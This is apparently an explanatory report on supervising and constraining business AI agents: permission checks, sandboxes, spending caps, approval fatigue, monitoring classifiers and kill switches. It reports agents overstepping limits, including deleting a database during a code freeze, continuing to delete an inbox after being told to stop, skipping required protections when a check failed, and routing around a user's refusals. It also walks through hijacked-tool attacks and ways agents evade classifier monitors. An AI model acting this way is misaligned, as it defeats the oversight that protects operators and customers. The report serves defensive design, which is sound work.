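The agent requests the $2,100 payment with a valid credential, and a program outside the agent compares the request with the operator's rules. The program has to check the recipient and the amount, because an agent allowed to use the payment system isn't allowed to make every payment through it. It also has to check every call. In one of the Five Eyes scenarios, an attacker takes over a support agent's scheduling tool. The agent still relies on permissions granted at start-up, and the attacker then reaches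 the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Oswal and Cadeddu's system blocks any action that no rule allows and records the attempt, so the operator can decide whether to write a rule for it. It keeps one record for each type of action, because a blocked agent may retry so often that a record of every attempt would fill the database. The system also checks a kill switch before each action, so an operator can stop an agent without waiting for its credential to expire.

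These checks delay every action, and each agent needs an extra program beside it to handle credentials, which the two authors call their biggest obstacle to adoption. They report no measured results. They admit that their component for verifying records showed as ready for fifty days while verifying nothing. An operator should therefore regularly send a forbidden request and confirm that the system refuses it.

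A check is also useless if the agent can go around it. An agent that can run code might write a program that contacts the payment service directly. A sandbox can prevent this if it holds no payment key and its only route out passes through the check. The sandbox also protects files outside it from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't make the agent's output safe. A purchasing plan based on a wrong sales figure will still be wrong.

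Network limits determine which addresses the sandbox can reach. The purchasing agent might need only the shop's tools and three suppliers' websites. If it can reach only those, an injected instruction can't make it send customer records to an attacker's server. The agent could still put the records in an email, if it has a mail tool, or type them into a permitted supplier's order form. Open internet access removes much of this protection. For example, an OpenAI agent with such access got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal during a test.

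The bank or payment service should enforce spending caps, because an agent may be able to change a limit stored in its own harness. The service also has to approve each payment and deduct it from the remaining allowance in a single operation, or two agents could both spend the same $3,000.

Finally, the operator can delay an agent's actions or make them reversible. If payments leave the account at 5 p.m., an employee has until then to cancel a bad one. For changes to prices or stock records, the shop can keep the old version and restore it. Emails can't be taken back once sent, so only a delay helps with them. But a customer may not want to wait until evening for a refund, and a delay is useless if nobody checks the queue.

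### Strict permissions or freedom inside a sandbox?

Some companies, such as Stripe with its coding agents, rely mainly on isolation. They run agents on disposable machines and let them do almost anything there. This suits exploratory work such as looking for a software fault, where an agent may need commands that nobody thought to put on an approved list. Each refusal slows the agent and might prompt it to look for a way around the restriction. A single boundary is also easier to test than hundreds of separate permissions, and if an agent deletes everything it can reach, the company loses only that machine.

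The argument for strict permissions is that most business tasks have to affect something outside the sandbox. A completely isolated refund agent can't pay a refund. Isolation also protects much less when the sandbox contains real customer records, which is why it matters so much that Stripe's machines hold none. Someone also has to check the work that leaves the sandbox. Stripe can let its agents act freely inside because its engineers review every change.

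The two approaches overlap, since the Five Eyes agencies also recommend sandboxes and isolation. The kettle shop could let a forecasting agent write and run any program, without internet access, on a copy of the sales figures with names and addresses removed. It could give the purchasing agent, which spends money, a few narrowly defined tools and check each call.

### A purchasing agent under an attacker's control

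The guidance's purchasing scenario shows why limits on money need to work together. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. Other agents trust whatever the purchasing agent approves. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's access through it. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

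The figures in this example are invented because the guidance gives none. The kettle shop has $400,000 in its bank account. The attacker controls the purchasing agent from Monday morning until an employee notices on Wednesday afternoon. The shop adds one limit at a time.

| Limits in force | Greatest loss over three days | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | Empty the account in one payment |
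| $5,000 cap per payment | $400,000 | Make 80 payments of $5,000 |
| Payment cap and $10,000 daily cap | $30,000 | Make two $5,000 payments a day |
| Both caps and an approved-payee list | $0 to a new account, but up to $30,000 to listed suppliers | Place useless orders, or work with a dishonest supplier |

The payment cap alone doesn't reduce the maximum loss, because software can make 80 payments in minutes. It still helps prevent a single large mistake. For example, it would have stopped the $39,060 kettle order, which a payee list would have allowed because the supplier was genuine.

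With a daily cap of $10,000, the total loss depends on how soon someone notices the attack. If it went on for a week, the shop could lose $70,000. The cap also has to apply to all the agents combined. If ten agents used the same compromised tool and each had its own $10,000 daily cap, the attacker could take $300,000 in three days.

The payee list stops payments to the attacker's own account only if it contains bank account numbers and the agent can't edit them. If it contains only suppliers' names, the attacker can change the kettle supplier's bank details and receive the money under that supplier's name. An employee with a separate login should make any changes to bank details, after confirming them with the supplier by phone.

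None of these limits covers contracts or data. The attacker could commit the shop to a $120,000 supply contract without moving any money, or email the customer list to a competitor. The shop would need a cap on total commitments and separate limits on email. The payment caps can also interfere with normal business. A genuine $6,000 order has to wait for an employee, and an attacker who uses up the daily allowance by 9:05 stops the shop from paying anyone else until the next day.

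### Two allowed actions, one leak

A check on each action can miss a harmful combination of actions. The shop's support agent needs to read customer files to find orders, and it needs to send email to answer questions. If it reads a file and then emails the contents to a stranger, it has used only permissions it is supposed to have.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take account of everything an agent has done so far on a task, which they call its path. They write each rule as a function:

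π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → a number between 0 and 1

Here *A* is the agent, *P* is the path so far, and *s*\* is the proposed next action. Σ holds facts about the whole fleet, such as which agents have read confidential data. The result is the probability that the next action would break the rule. A program outside the agent calculates it before the action happens. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can repeat the calculation later.

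Ordinary permissions are a simple case of this function that depends only on the agent and the type of action. For example, they return 0 if the agent may send email and 1 if it may not, regardless of what it has just read. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes a bad path less likely, but it doesn't calculate or block anything.

One example rule from Kaptein and colleagues scores messages to outsiders by the most sensitive data the agent has seen. Suppose the shop rates data from 0 to 5 and gives customer files a 4. An email to an outsider scores 0 before the agent opens a customer file and 0.8 (4/5) afterwards. The operator decides which scores let an action through, which pause it for a person or a warning, and which end the task. The program can store a few values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path each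 time.

This rule would be too broad for the refund agent, which reads a customer's record and then writes to that customer on almost every job. Each ordinary reply would score 0.8. The shop needs a more precise rule, such as one that checks whether the recipient's address matches the record the agent opened.

When several rules apply, the combined score is the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

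*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

This formula treats the rules as independent. If twenty rules each return a low score of 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, and the system may block an action that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues advise operators to run a new rule without enforcing it at first and check what it would have blocked. The aim is to maximize useful work while keeping the expected number of violations within a set limit, since blocking every action would prevent all violations but also all useful work.

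The fleet-wide facts in Σ matter when agents share work. If the support agent reads a customer file and passes a summary to a marketing agent, the marketing agent's own path contains no sensitive file, so its email looks harmless unless the summary comes with the support agent's history. According to the paper, how much of that history to pass on is an open problem.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) addresses a related weakness, in which an agent gains access it lacks by calling another agent. In this design, an agent acting for others has only the permissions that everyone in the chain shares. If the refund agent asks a staffing agent for payroll data, the request fails because the refund agent doesn't have permission to see it. Tallam works for Kamiwaza, a software vendor, and tested only the core of the design, without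 live agents.

Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a product of this kind. Kyvvu's scores rate severity, because nobody has enough records of real violations to convert the scores into probabilities. The approach also misses steps inside a program that the agent writes and runs as a single action. Even so, no experiment is needed to support the central argument that a rule based on earlier actions can work only if the system keeps a record of them.

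### When a protective check stops working

If the service that checks suppliers' bank details goes down just as the purchasing agent is about to pay, the agent might look for another way to pay and find a tool that skips the check. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do this.

Researchers gave seven models twelve kinds of task, each with a required protection. Agents had to back up a file before changing it, scan a file before uploading it, or confirm their access rights before querying a database. All the services worked in some of the 756 runs, random services failed in others, and the protective service failed in the rest. The researchers judged the results by what happened to the files, uploads and databases, and ignored the agents' own reports.

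When the protective service failed, agents continued without it in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), compared with 9 of 247 (3.6%) when the failures were random. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so an operator checking only the results would have seen nothing wrong. Nobody had sent the agents a malicious instruction. An attacker could make the service fail from outside, for example by using up a request limit that the scanning service shares with other programs.

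Agents also lost the required protection in 84 of 251 runs (33.5%) in which every service worked, so a written procedure was weak protection even when nothing failed. Models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted failures, while GPT-4.1 mini ignored it from the start in 25 of 36.

Telling the agent clearly about the failure did not solve the problem. In a second experiment with four models and 1,296 runs, some agents could verify a signed statement that the protection was missing, but they still took unprotected actions in 68 runs.

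Ma and colleagues then built ARGUS, a system that attaches each requirement to the final effect instead of to a particular tool. An upload needs a valid scan whichever tool performs it. ARGUS does this in three parts:

- The first keeps a list of requirements and the evidence for each. A scan counts only for the exact contents of the file and its destination, so changing the file makes the scan invalid.
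- The second tests an agent's proposed detour on a copy, without touching the real system. It accepts a plan that copies a file and then edits it, but rejects one that edits the file first, because that backup would not preserve the original.
- The third checks the requirements again immediately before each real action, in case something has changed since the test.

In a further 864 runs, the researchers compared agents with no defence, agents that the system simply blocked, and agents that it blocked and then told how to meet the requirement safely. All 97 losses of protection occurred without a defence, and none occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with one. A gate covering every route should prevent all such losses, so the result shows that the gate worked in this test environment, where the researchers knew all the routes.

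More usefully, adding guidance to blocking helped some models finish more tasks when the protective service failed. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance, and DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve. Several of these models are old, so the failure rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Their age matters less for a gate outside the model, because the gate doesn't depend on the model choosing well.

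Permissions can also change while an agent is working. In scripted tests without a model, a version of ARGUS that relied on permissions from the start of a session rejected none of 112 actions whose permission had since expired or changed, while a version that checked again at the time of each action rejected them all. In the payment tests, changing a fee from 20 to 21 invalidated the earlier approval, even though 21 was still within the limit.

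For the kettle shop, this means the payment should wait if the bank-details check is down. The agent can retry or use another check that the operator has approved as equivalent. If neither works, it should stop and tell an employee. Engineers call this failing closed. Kaptein and colleagues recommend it, as do Oswal and Cadeddu, but it means an outage in one checking service can stop every agent that depends on it. The shop can reduce the disruption by letting agents continue with harmless work, such as answering questions about opening hours, while payments wait.

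### Payments that nobody can reverse

Delays and corrections are most useful before money moves, because some payments are final. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, an April 2026 review by Mao, Wang and colleagues, examines agents that hold digital wallets or payment credentials. A single prompt injection can cause such an agent to make a transfer that nobody can undo.

The review describes four levels of freedom. At the first, an agent can only give advice. At the second, it can make routine payments of types that people have approved in advance. At the third, it can make a wide range of payments within set rules, and at the fourth, it can manage money without approval for individual transactions. A shop new to agent payments would be wise to stay at the second level and let people handle exceptions.

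Several new payment systems try to protect against errors and misuse. With the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an agent first states what it intends to buy, and software can check the payment against that statement before sending it. If the purchasing agent intends to buy 100 kettles for $2,100 but the payment is for $21,000, the check catches the error. It can't catch a mistaken intention, such as the agents' decision to order 1,860 kettles. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments network Tempo, can tie a payment credential to the exact contents of one request, so that nobody can reuse the credential for a different request.

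Escrow gives the shop another chance to catch a problem, because a third party holds the money until the goods arrive and returns it if they don't. The Agent Commerce Protocol lets an evaluator agent decide whether a seller has delivered, but an attacker who fools that agent can get the money released. Agents on one platform had already exchanged more than $3 million without escrow or verification, according to an unaudited estimate in a proposal for a related standard.

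In early 2026, most of these systems were still drafts or had few users. Mao and colleagues considered the Machine Payments Protocol the most mature. Their review draws on 142 works, but it focuses on blockchain and software-based payments, and there is little direct evidence for some of the twelve routes of attack it lists. It barely covers ordinary bank transfers, which the kettle shop uses. The practical precautions for those are the caps, the payee list and a delay before the transfer leaves.

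### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to turn existing identity technology into practical instructions for agents. In February 2026 it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which consists mostly of questions, such as how a company should identify its agents and how agents differ from other software. NIST received more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project aims to adapt widely used standards instead of inventing new ones. One such standard is OAuth, which lets one program use another on someone's behalf.

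*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post written for NIST in August, argues that agents need a strong identity system. According to @IT's summary, the post warns against habits such as sharing employees' credentials with agents, leaving long-lived keys in settings files and giving an agent all of its user's permissions. The post also warns that people who receive too many approval requests start accepting them by reflex. One alternative it mentions is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance and the agent can't exceed. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens.

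The most specific result so far is the list of ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on October 27. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, which the operator can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be limited, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The system that authorizes an agent's actions should be separate from the model that chooses them.

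NIST acknowledges that current standards and products can't yet meet all ten principles. It plans to test commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with working examples and build instructions. For agents that act for consumers, even work on how a website should tell the person from the agent is at an early stage.

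## How can a few people supervise many agents?

If fifty agents each ask for six approvals an hour, an employee who answers them all gets 300 requests an hour and has 12 seconds for each, with no breaks. That is enough time to read a name and an amount, but not to open the sales records and check whether the kettle shop needs 1,860 more kettles. If the agents ask only before actions that change something, and those make up 3% of the requests, the employee gets nine an hour and has more than six minutes for each.

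These figures are only an illustration. Real requests arrive in bursts, for example when one faulty price list confuses every purchasing agent in the same minute. The 3% also depends on the work. An agent that investigates faults mostly reads, but two of the refund agent's three actions, the payment and the email, change something.

### A triage agent at Amazon Web Services

The AWS team that runs the servers behind the coding tool Kiro uses an agent to triage alarms, which means working out whether an alarm is real, what broke and who is affected. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, which leaves about 3% that do more. AWS sells Kiro, and the agent runs on the same version that customers use, so the post also advertises the product.

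Each alarm opens a ticket, and a program that watches the ticket queues starts a separate agent session for it. The agent has an index of 107 playbooks and opens the one that fits the alarm. It then searches logs and past investigations, and hands side questions to cheaper models. When a judgement is unclear, the system asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. The agent posts its diagnosis on the ticket and links each claim to the query that produced it.

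At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm reported that responses from an AI model were stalling partway through. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had found that customers were affected and had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and typed one sentence to choose the next step.

The team made the agent easier to trust by making its work easy to check and limiting the damage its mistakes can do. Engineers write its rules and playbooks as plain text files and review them like code. They have corrected the agent hundreds of times over thousands of runs, and later sessions receive those corrections. The agent can't change the AWS accounts it investigates because its credentials there are read-only. Engineers decide whether to take the actions it recommends, and they review any new playbooks it drafts.

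A read-only agent can still cause harm if a tired engineer accepts a wrong diagnosis and repairs the wrong thing. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) describes models as excellent at reading logs but prone to confusing correlation with cause. According to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, the game company Krafton also limits its agents to assisting people during incidents, because a wrong action could be hard to undo. Krafton's average repair time has fallen from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, but Junghun Kim, an engineer there, credited the company's response process, not AI.

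### One engineer with fifty agents

Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, told Doerrfeld (2026) in *One engineer, 50 agents* that one engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running at once. That figure is a maximum, and Kam's company sells Kiro. At OpenAI, most engineers began to lose track after three to five coding sessions.

Kam's engineers spend much of their time planning. They divide the work and write down team conventions so that each agent can run with little interruption. Without this planning, Kam said, an agent produces code that suits its own task but causes trouble for everyone else.

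Kam also sorts decisions by how hard they are to reverse. Amazon calls an easily reversed decision a "two-way door" and one that is hard to reverse a "one-way door". Optional add-ons for Kiro are two-way doors, so the team releases them quickly. How Kiro stores memory is a one-way door, because customers come to rely on it. The kettle shop could use the same test to decide what its employees check first, putting bank transfers ahead of price changes.

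Doerrfeld's article warns that people can game counts of lines of code and pull requests. It recommends tracking rollbacks and re-prompts, which show how often people had to undo an agent's work or ask again.

### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they do push back when they see the whole job instead of one command.

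Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone whose own database was at risk.

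People did better in a smaller study with clearer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of these seven actions. The plain language and small number of requests may have helped, though most of the actions were less alarming than a dangerous command.

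Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Some participants joined this group without random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Participants felt about equally in control under every arrangement, so an operator can't judge its oversight by asking staff how in control they feel.

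Developers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the real figures may be worse. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

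The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative; for example, it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do. For a payment, a useful request would show the supplier, the amount, the usual order size and whether the shop can get the money back.

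Experienced users rely less on approvals. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps to 9%, so these users seem to watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. The study, reprinted in The Greek Courier (2026), notes that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some users may have changed a setting they never liked. Watching also becomes less effective as the number of agents grows.

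*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it, because as agents do more of the work, supervisors get less practice at the work they have to judge. It recommends rotating supervisors, training them to notice fatigue and giving them ways to keep their skills. It is a position paper and doesn't test these remedies. An operator can at least measure the problem by occasionally sending harmless fake invoices to the people who approve payments and counting how many they catch.

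### Letting an automated check decide

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, which became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. A model trained to sort actions into safe and risky checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Gomes and McPeak, of the rival coding tool Cursor, also write that people stop reading approval requests after enough of them, and Cursor has released a similar feature.

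In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic sells the product, and the remaining 11% could still matter. Willison (2026) was convinced that auto mode beats constant approvals, but asked for more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He doubted that any version could stop an agent from running a malicious package that looked like part of a normal test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which an earlier version missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios, partly because agents could make risky changes by editing files, which bypassed the classifier. The testers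 deliberately made the scenarios ambiguous, so the 81%, like the 89%, is not typical of daily work.

Some companies combine the classifier with human approval for a few kinds of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes three such companies. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every call by hand when an agent touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

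### Reviewers with the same blind spots

An operator can also have one agent review another's finished work. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of errors. If two reviewers miss errors independently, both will miss the same error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same errors, the second catches nothing new, and 20% of errors get through.

Most pairs of models fall in between. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16φ, where φ is the correlation between their mistakes (0 if the mistakes are independent, 1 if they are identical). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average φ of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. At that level, both reviewers would miss about 10% of errors. The models in the study judged how sentences relate to each other, so the 10% is only a rough guide for reviews of invoices or code.

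The same correlation limits larger panels. Kohli's nine judges carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones, by the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ). Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

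Using a reviewer model from a different company than the agent's model may help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges tended to overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own provider. The poor record of Project Vend's manager agent is consistent with this finding.

But a reviewer that runs on a different model can make good work worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 review each other's code. Claude's reviews fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failed drafts and broke 5 that had worked. GPT-5.5's reviews fixed only 3 of Claude's failed drafts and broke 13 that had worked. An operator who counts only the errors a reviewer catches won't notice this damage.

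Current models also struggle to review code that rests on a false assumption. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), none of ten models reliably distinguished correct code from wrong code. The lenient ones, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of wrong code. The strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of correct code, which would leave people to sort through many false objections. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found that some reviewers described a defect and passed the code anyway. In one setting, a Claude Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The harness should therefore hold any work whose review describes a serious problem, whatever the verdict.

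A person and a model together catch more bugs than either does alone. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on known bugs, half of which people had caught before the code was merged and half of which they had missed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second. Together, the people and the model would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs, close to the 86% expected if their mistakes were independent. The people's rate was 50% because of how the researchers built the test, so the results don't show that the model is the better reviewer. Performance fell by up to 25.5% when the researchers tried the same agent on their company's own code.

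### Samples, alerts and logs

Each method of supervision misses something different and depends on different records.

| Method | What it can miss | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Harm spread over several requests that each look harmless | The exact action, its likely effect, the evidence for it and who approved it |
| Review afterwards | Damage that is already permanent | Every action, with the old value of anything that changed |
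| Sampling | Rare errors | A complete list of actions to draw from, including those that seemed to succeed |
| Alerts on unusual behaviour | Harm that looks like normal work | Live counts of actions, amounts and refusals for each agent |
| AI reviewers | Errors the worker and reviewer have in common | The original records as well as the worker's summary |
| Emergency stop | Damage done before anyone uses it | Which agents are running, which keys they hold and what they have left unfinished |

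People often skip review even when they know they need it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code, ran the survey. Some companies now require a second person's review, as AWS did for access to live systems after its outage.

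Sampling takes less time because people check only a random share of the work. Suppose the kettle shop pays 2,000 refunds a month and an employee checks 5% of them. If a misread rule causes errors in 100 refunds, the sample will almost certainly include at least one. If it affects only ten, the chance of catching one is about 40%. Because sampling can miss rare errors, the shop should check every large refund and sample only the small ones. Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* describes an automated system that samples thousands of sessions a day from consenting users and has a language model examine each agent's actions for mistakes and wasted steps.

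Alerts cover every action but can overwhelm the people who receive them. If agents take 10,000 actions a day and five are harmful, an alert that catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce four real warnings and about 100 false ones. An employee who finds 25 false alarms for each real one may soon dismiss alerts as quickly as approval requests. It can help to combine signals such as a new payee, an unusually large amount and a recent change of bank details. Outside testers found gaps in one leading AI laboratory's monitoring of its own agents in 2026, so a smaller operator should test its alerts before relying on them.

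The log should record each tool call, its result, the agent and task behind it, and the version of the instructions in force. The harness or the tool should write the log, and agents should not be able to edit it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents wanted a lasting activity record or audit log, but 42% said they sometimes skipped or cut short reviewing an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. People are more likely to read a short list of payments, deletions and refused requests, with links to the details.

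### Stopping one agent or all of them

Telling an agent to stop may not work. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

An emergency stop therefore has to work outside the model. To stop a single agent, the operator should withdraw its credentials, end its program and put its task on hold. If the task isn't on hold, an orchestrator like Symphony treats an agent that stops responding as crashed and restarts it. The operator also has to stop any helpers the agent started, which may have their own credentials.

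Stopping one agent makes sense when the fault is confined to its task. If the cause could be a bad instruction, a malicious skill or a false record in shared memory, other agents may be using it too, and the operator should stop every agent that does. Either stop can interrupt work halfway, such as after a refund has left the bank but before the customer hears about it. An employee can then use the log and the payment key to finish the job without paying twice.

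People are often too slow to stop an agent in time, as with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Software can automatically stop damage that builds up more slowly. If the shop normally pays ten refunds an hour, its payment system could pause refunds after thirty in an hour and alert an employee. At $42 per refund, the shop would pay out at most $1,260 in that hour.

Customers keep writing while all the agents are off, so the shop should practise a full stop on a quiet day, with employees answering emails and paying urgent refunds by hand. If nobody remembers how to do that work, the shop will be reluctant to stop its agents when it needs to.

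## How are lessons recorded and shared?

An agent starts each run with only the text its harness supplies. If it orders 1,860 kettles for a shop that needed 100, it won't remember the mistake in later runs as an employee would, so the operator has to record the lesson where those runs, or the software around them, will use it. Other businesses can learn from the mistake only if the operator shares it.

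### After the kettle order

A postmortem of that kettle order would trace the error back through four agents to the reporting agent, which misread 40 kettles in the warehouse file as 40 cartons of twelve. The shop could then make several changes.

The shop could turn the accident into a test. Whenever it changes the model or the instructions, it would run the reporting agent in a sandbox on a saved copy of the file and check that the agent reports 40 kettles. A single pass proves little, because an agent can give different answers to the same input. If the agent misreads the file 5% of the time, the error has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs and a 95% chance in 60 runs.

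The shop could also change the purchasing agent's permissions so that it can't place an order above $5,000 without an employee's approval. It could write a runbook for its staff, a list of steps to follow when something goes wrong. The runbook might explain how to stop the purchasing agent, whom to call at the supplier to cancel an order, and how to find any prices an agent changed because of the false forecast.

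The easiest change is to add a sentence to the agents' instructions, such as "The warehouse file counts single kettles, not cartons." For coding agents, such sentences usually go in a file named AGENTS.md (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code), which the harness adds to the model's input at the start of every session. The operator could instead put the sentence in a skill for stock reports, or the agent could save it as a note in its memory. Anthropic advises adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a review finds something Claude should have known, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026).

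A written instruction makes the mistake less likely, but an enforced limit applies whatever the agent does. If the reporting agent reads the file daily and misses the sentence once in 200 readings, the shop still gets a false report about twice a year. Real agents can do much worse. In Ma and colleagues' tests, agents skipped a required protection in a third of the runs where nothing was broken. The Replit agent deleted SaaStr's database during a code freeze.

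The shop needs the limit to cap the cost of errors, but it still needs the sentence to make them rarer. The limit would hold a $39,060 order, but a misreading that led to a $4,000 order would get through. Limits can also block legitimate work, as SaaStr found with its guardrails.

Many software teams write down rules that a program could enforce. Dos Santos and colleagues examined instruction files from 100 popular public projects and confirmed that 58 of them repeated rules, such as those for indentation and naming, that ordinary checking tools already handle. Removing those lines leaves more room for rules that no program can check.

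### Do instruction files help?

More than 60,000 public projects have one of these files, but the evidence that they improve an agent's work is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file, and on another 300 tasks from better-known projects that had none. Each agent attempted the tasks without a file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' own file where there was one.

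Compared with working without a file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and the generated files lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files increased costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets, and the developers' files also made runs more expensive. The agents followed the instructions in the files, which led them to run more tests and read more files.

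Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that agents worked faster with an AGENTS.md file. On 124 small changes from ten projects, the median run took 70 seconds with the file and 99 without it. The agent also wrote 17% less text in the median run, although total token use, which includes everything it read, was about 1% higher. Both teams used versions of GPT-5.2, so the model probably doesn't explain their different results. The tasks might explain them, since Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines. They inspected 50 results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they didn't test whether the finished code worked, so some of the faster runs may have produced worse code.

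A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), found no measurable gain in correctness on three projects, though it could not rule out a gain of less than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the file did reduce unnecessary runs of the whole test suite.

All three studies measured ordinary tasks, while the sentence about cartons is meant to prevent a rare and expensive mistake. A rule that prevented one deleted database in 10,000 tasks would make no visible difference to an average over 138 tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues' logs are more useful here because they show whether agents act on what a file says. Agents used a software tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Agents therefore seem to follow short, specific instructions most of the time. General descriptions of the project did not help them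 find the right files sooner. None of this research covers refunds or purchasing, where a file might contain policies that an agent has no other way to learn.

### When a rule goes out of date

Suppose the warehouse changes its system in March and starts listing cartons. The sentence that fixed the first mistake now causes the opposite one. The file lists 40 cartons, the agent reports 40 kettles instead of 480, and the shop runs out of stock.

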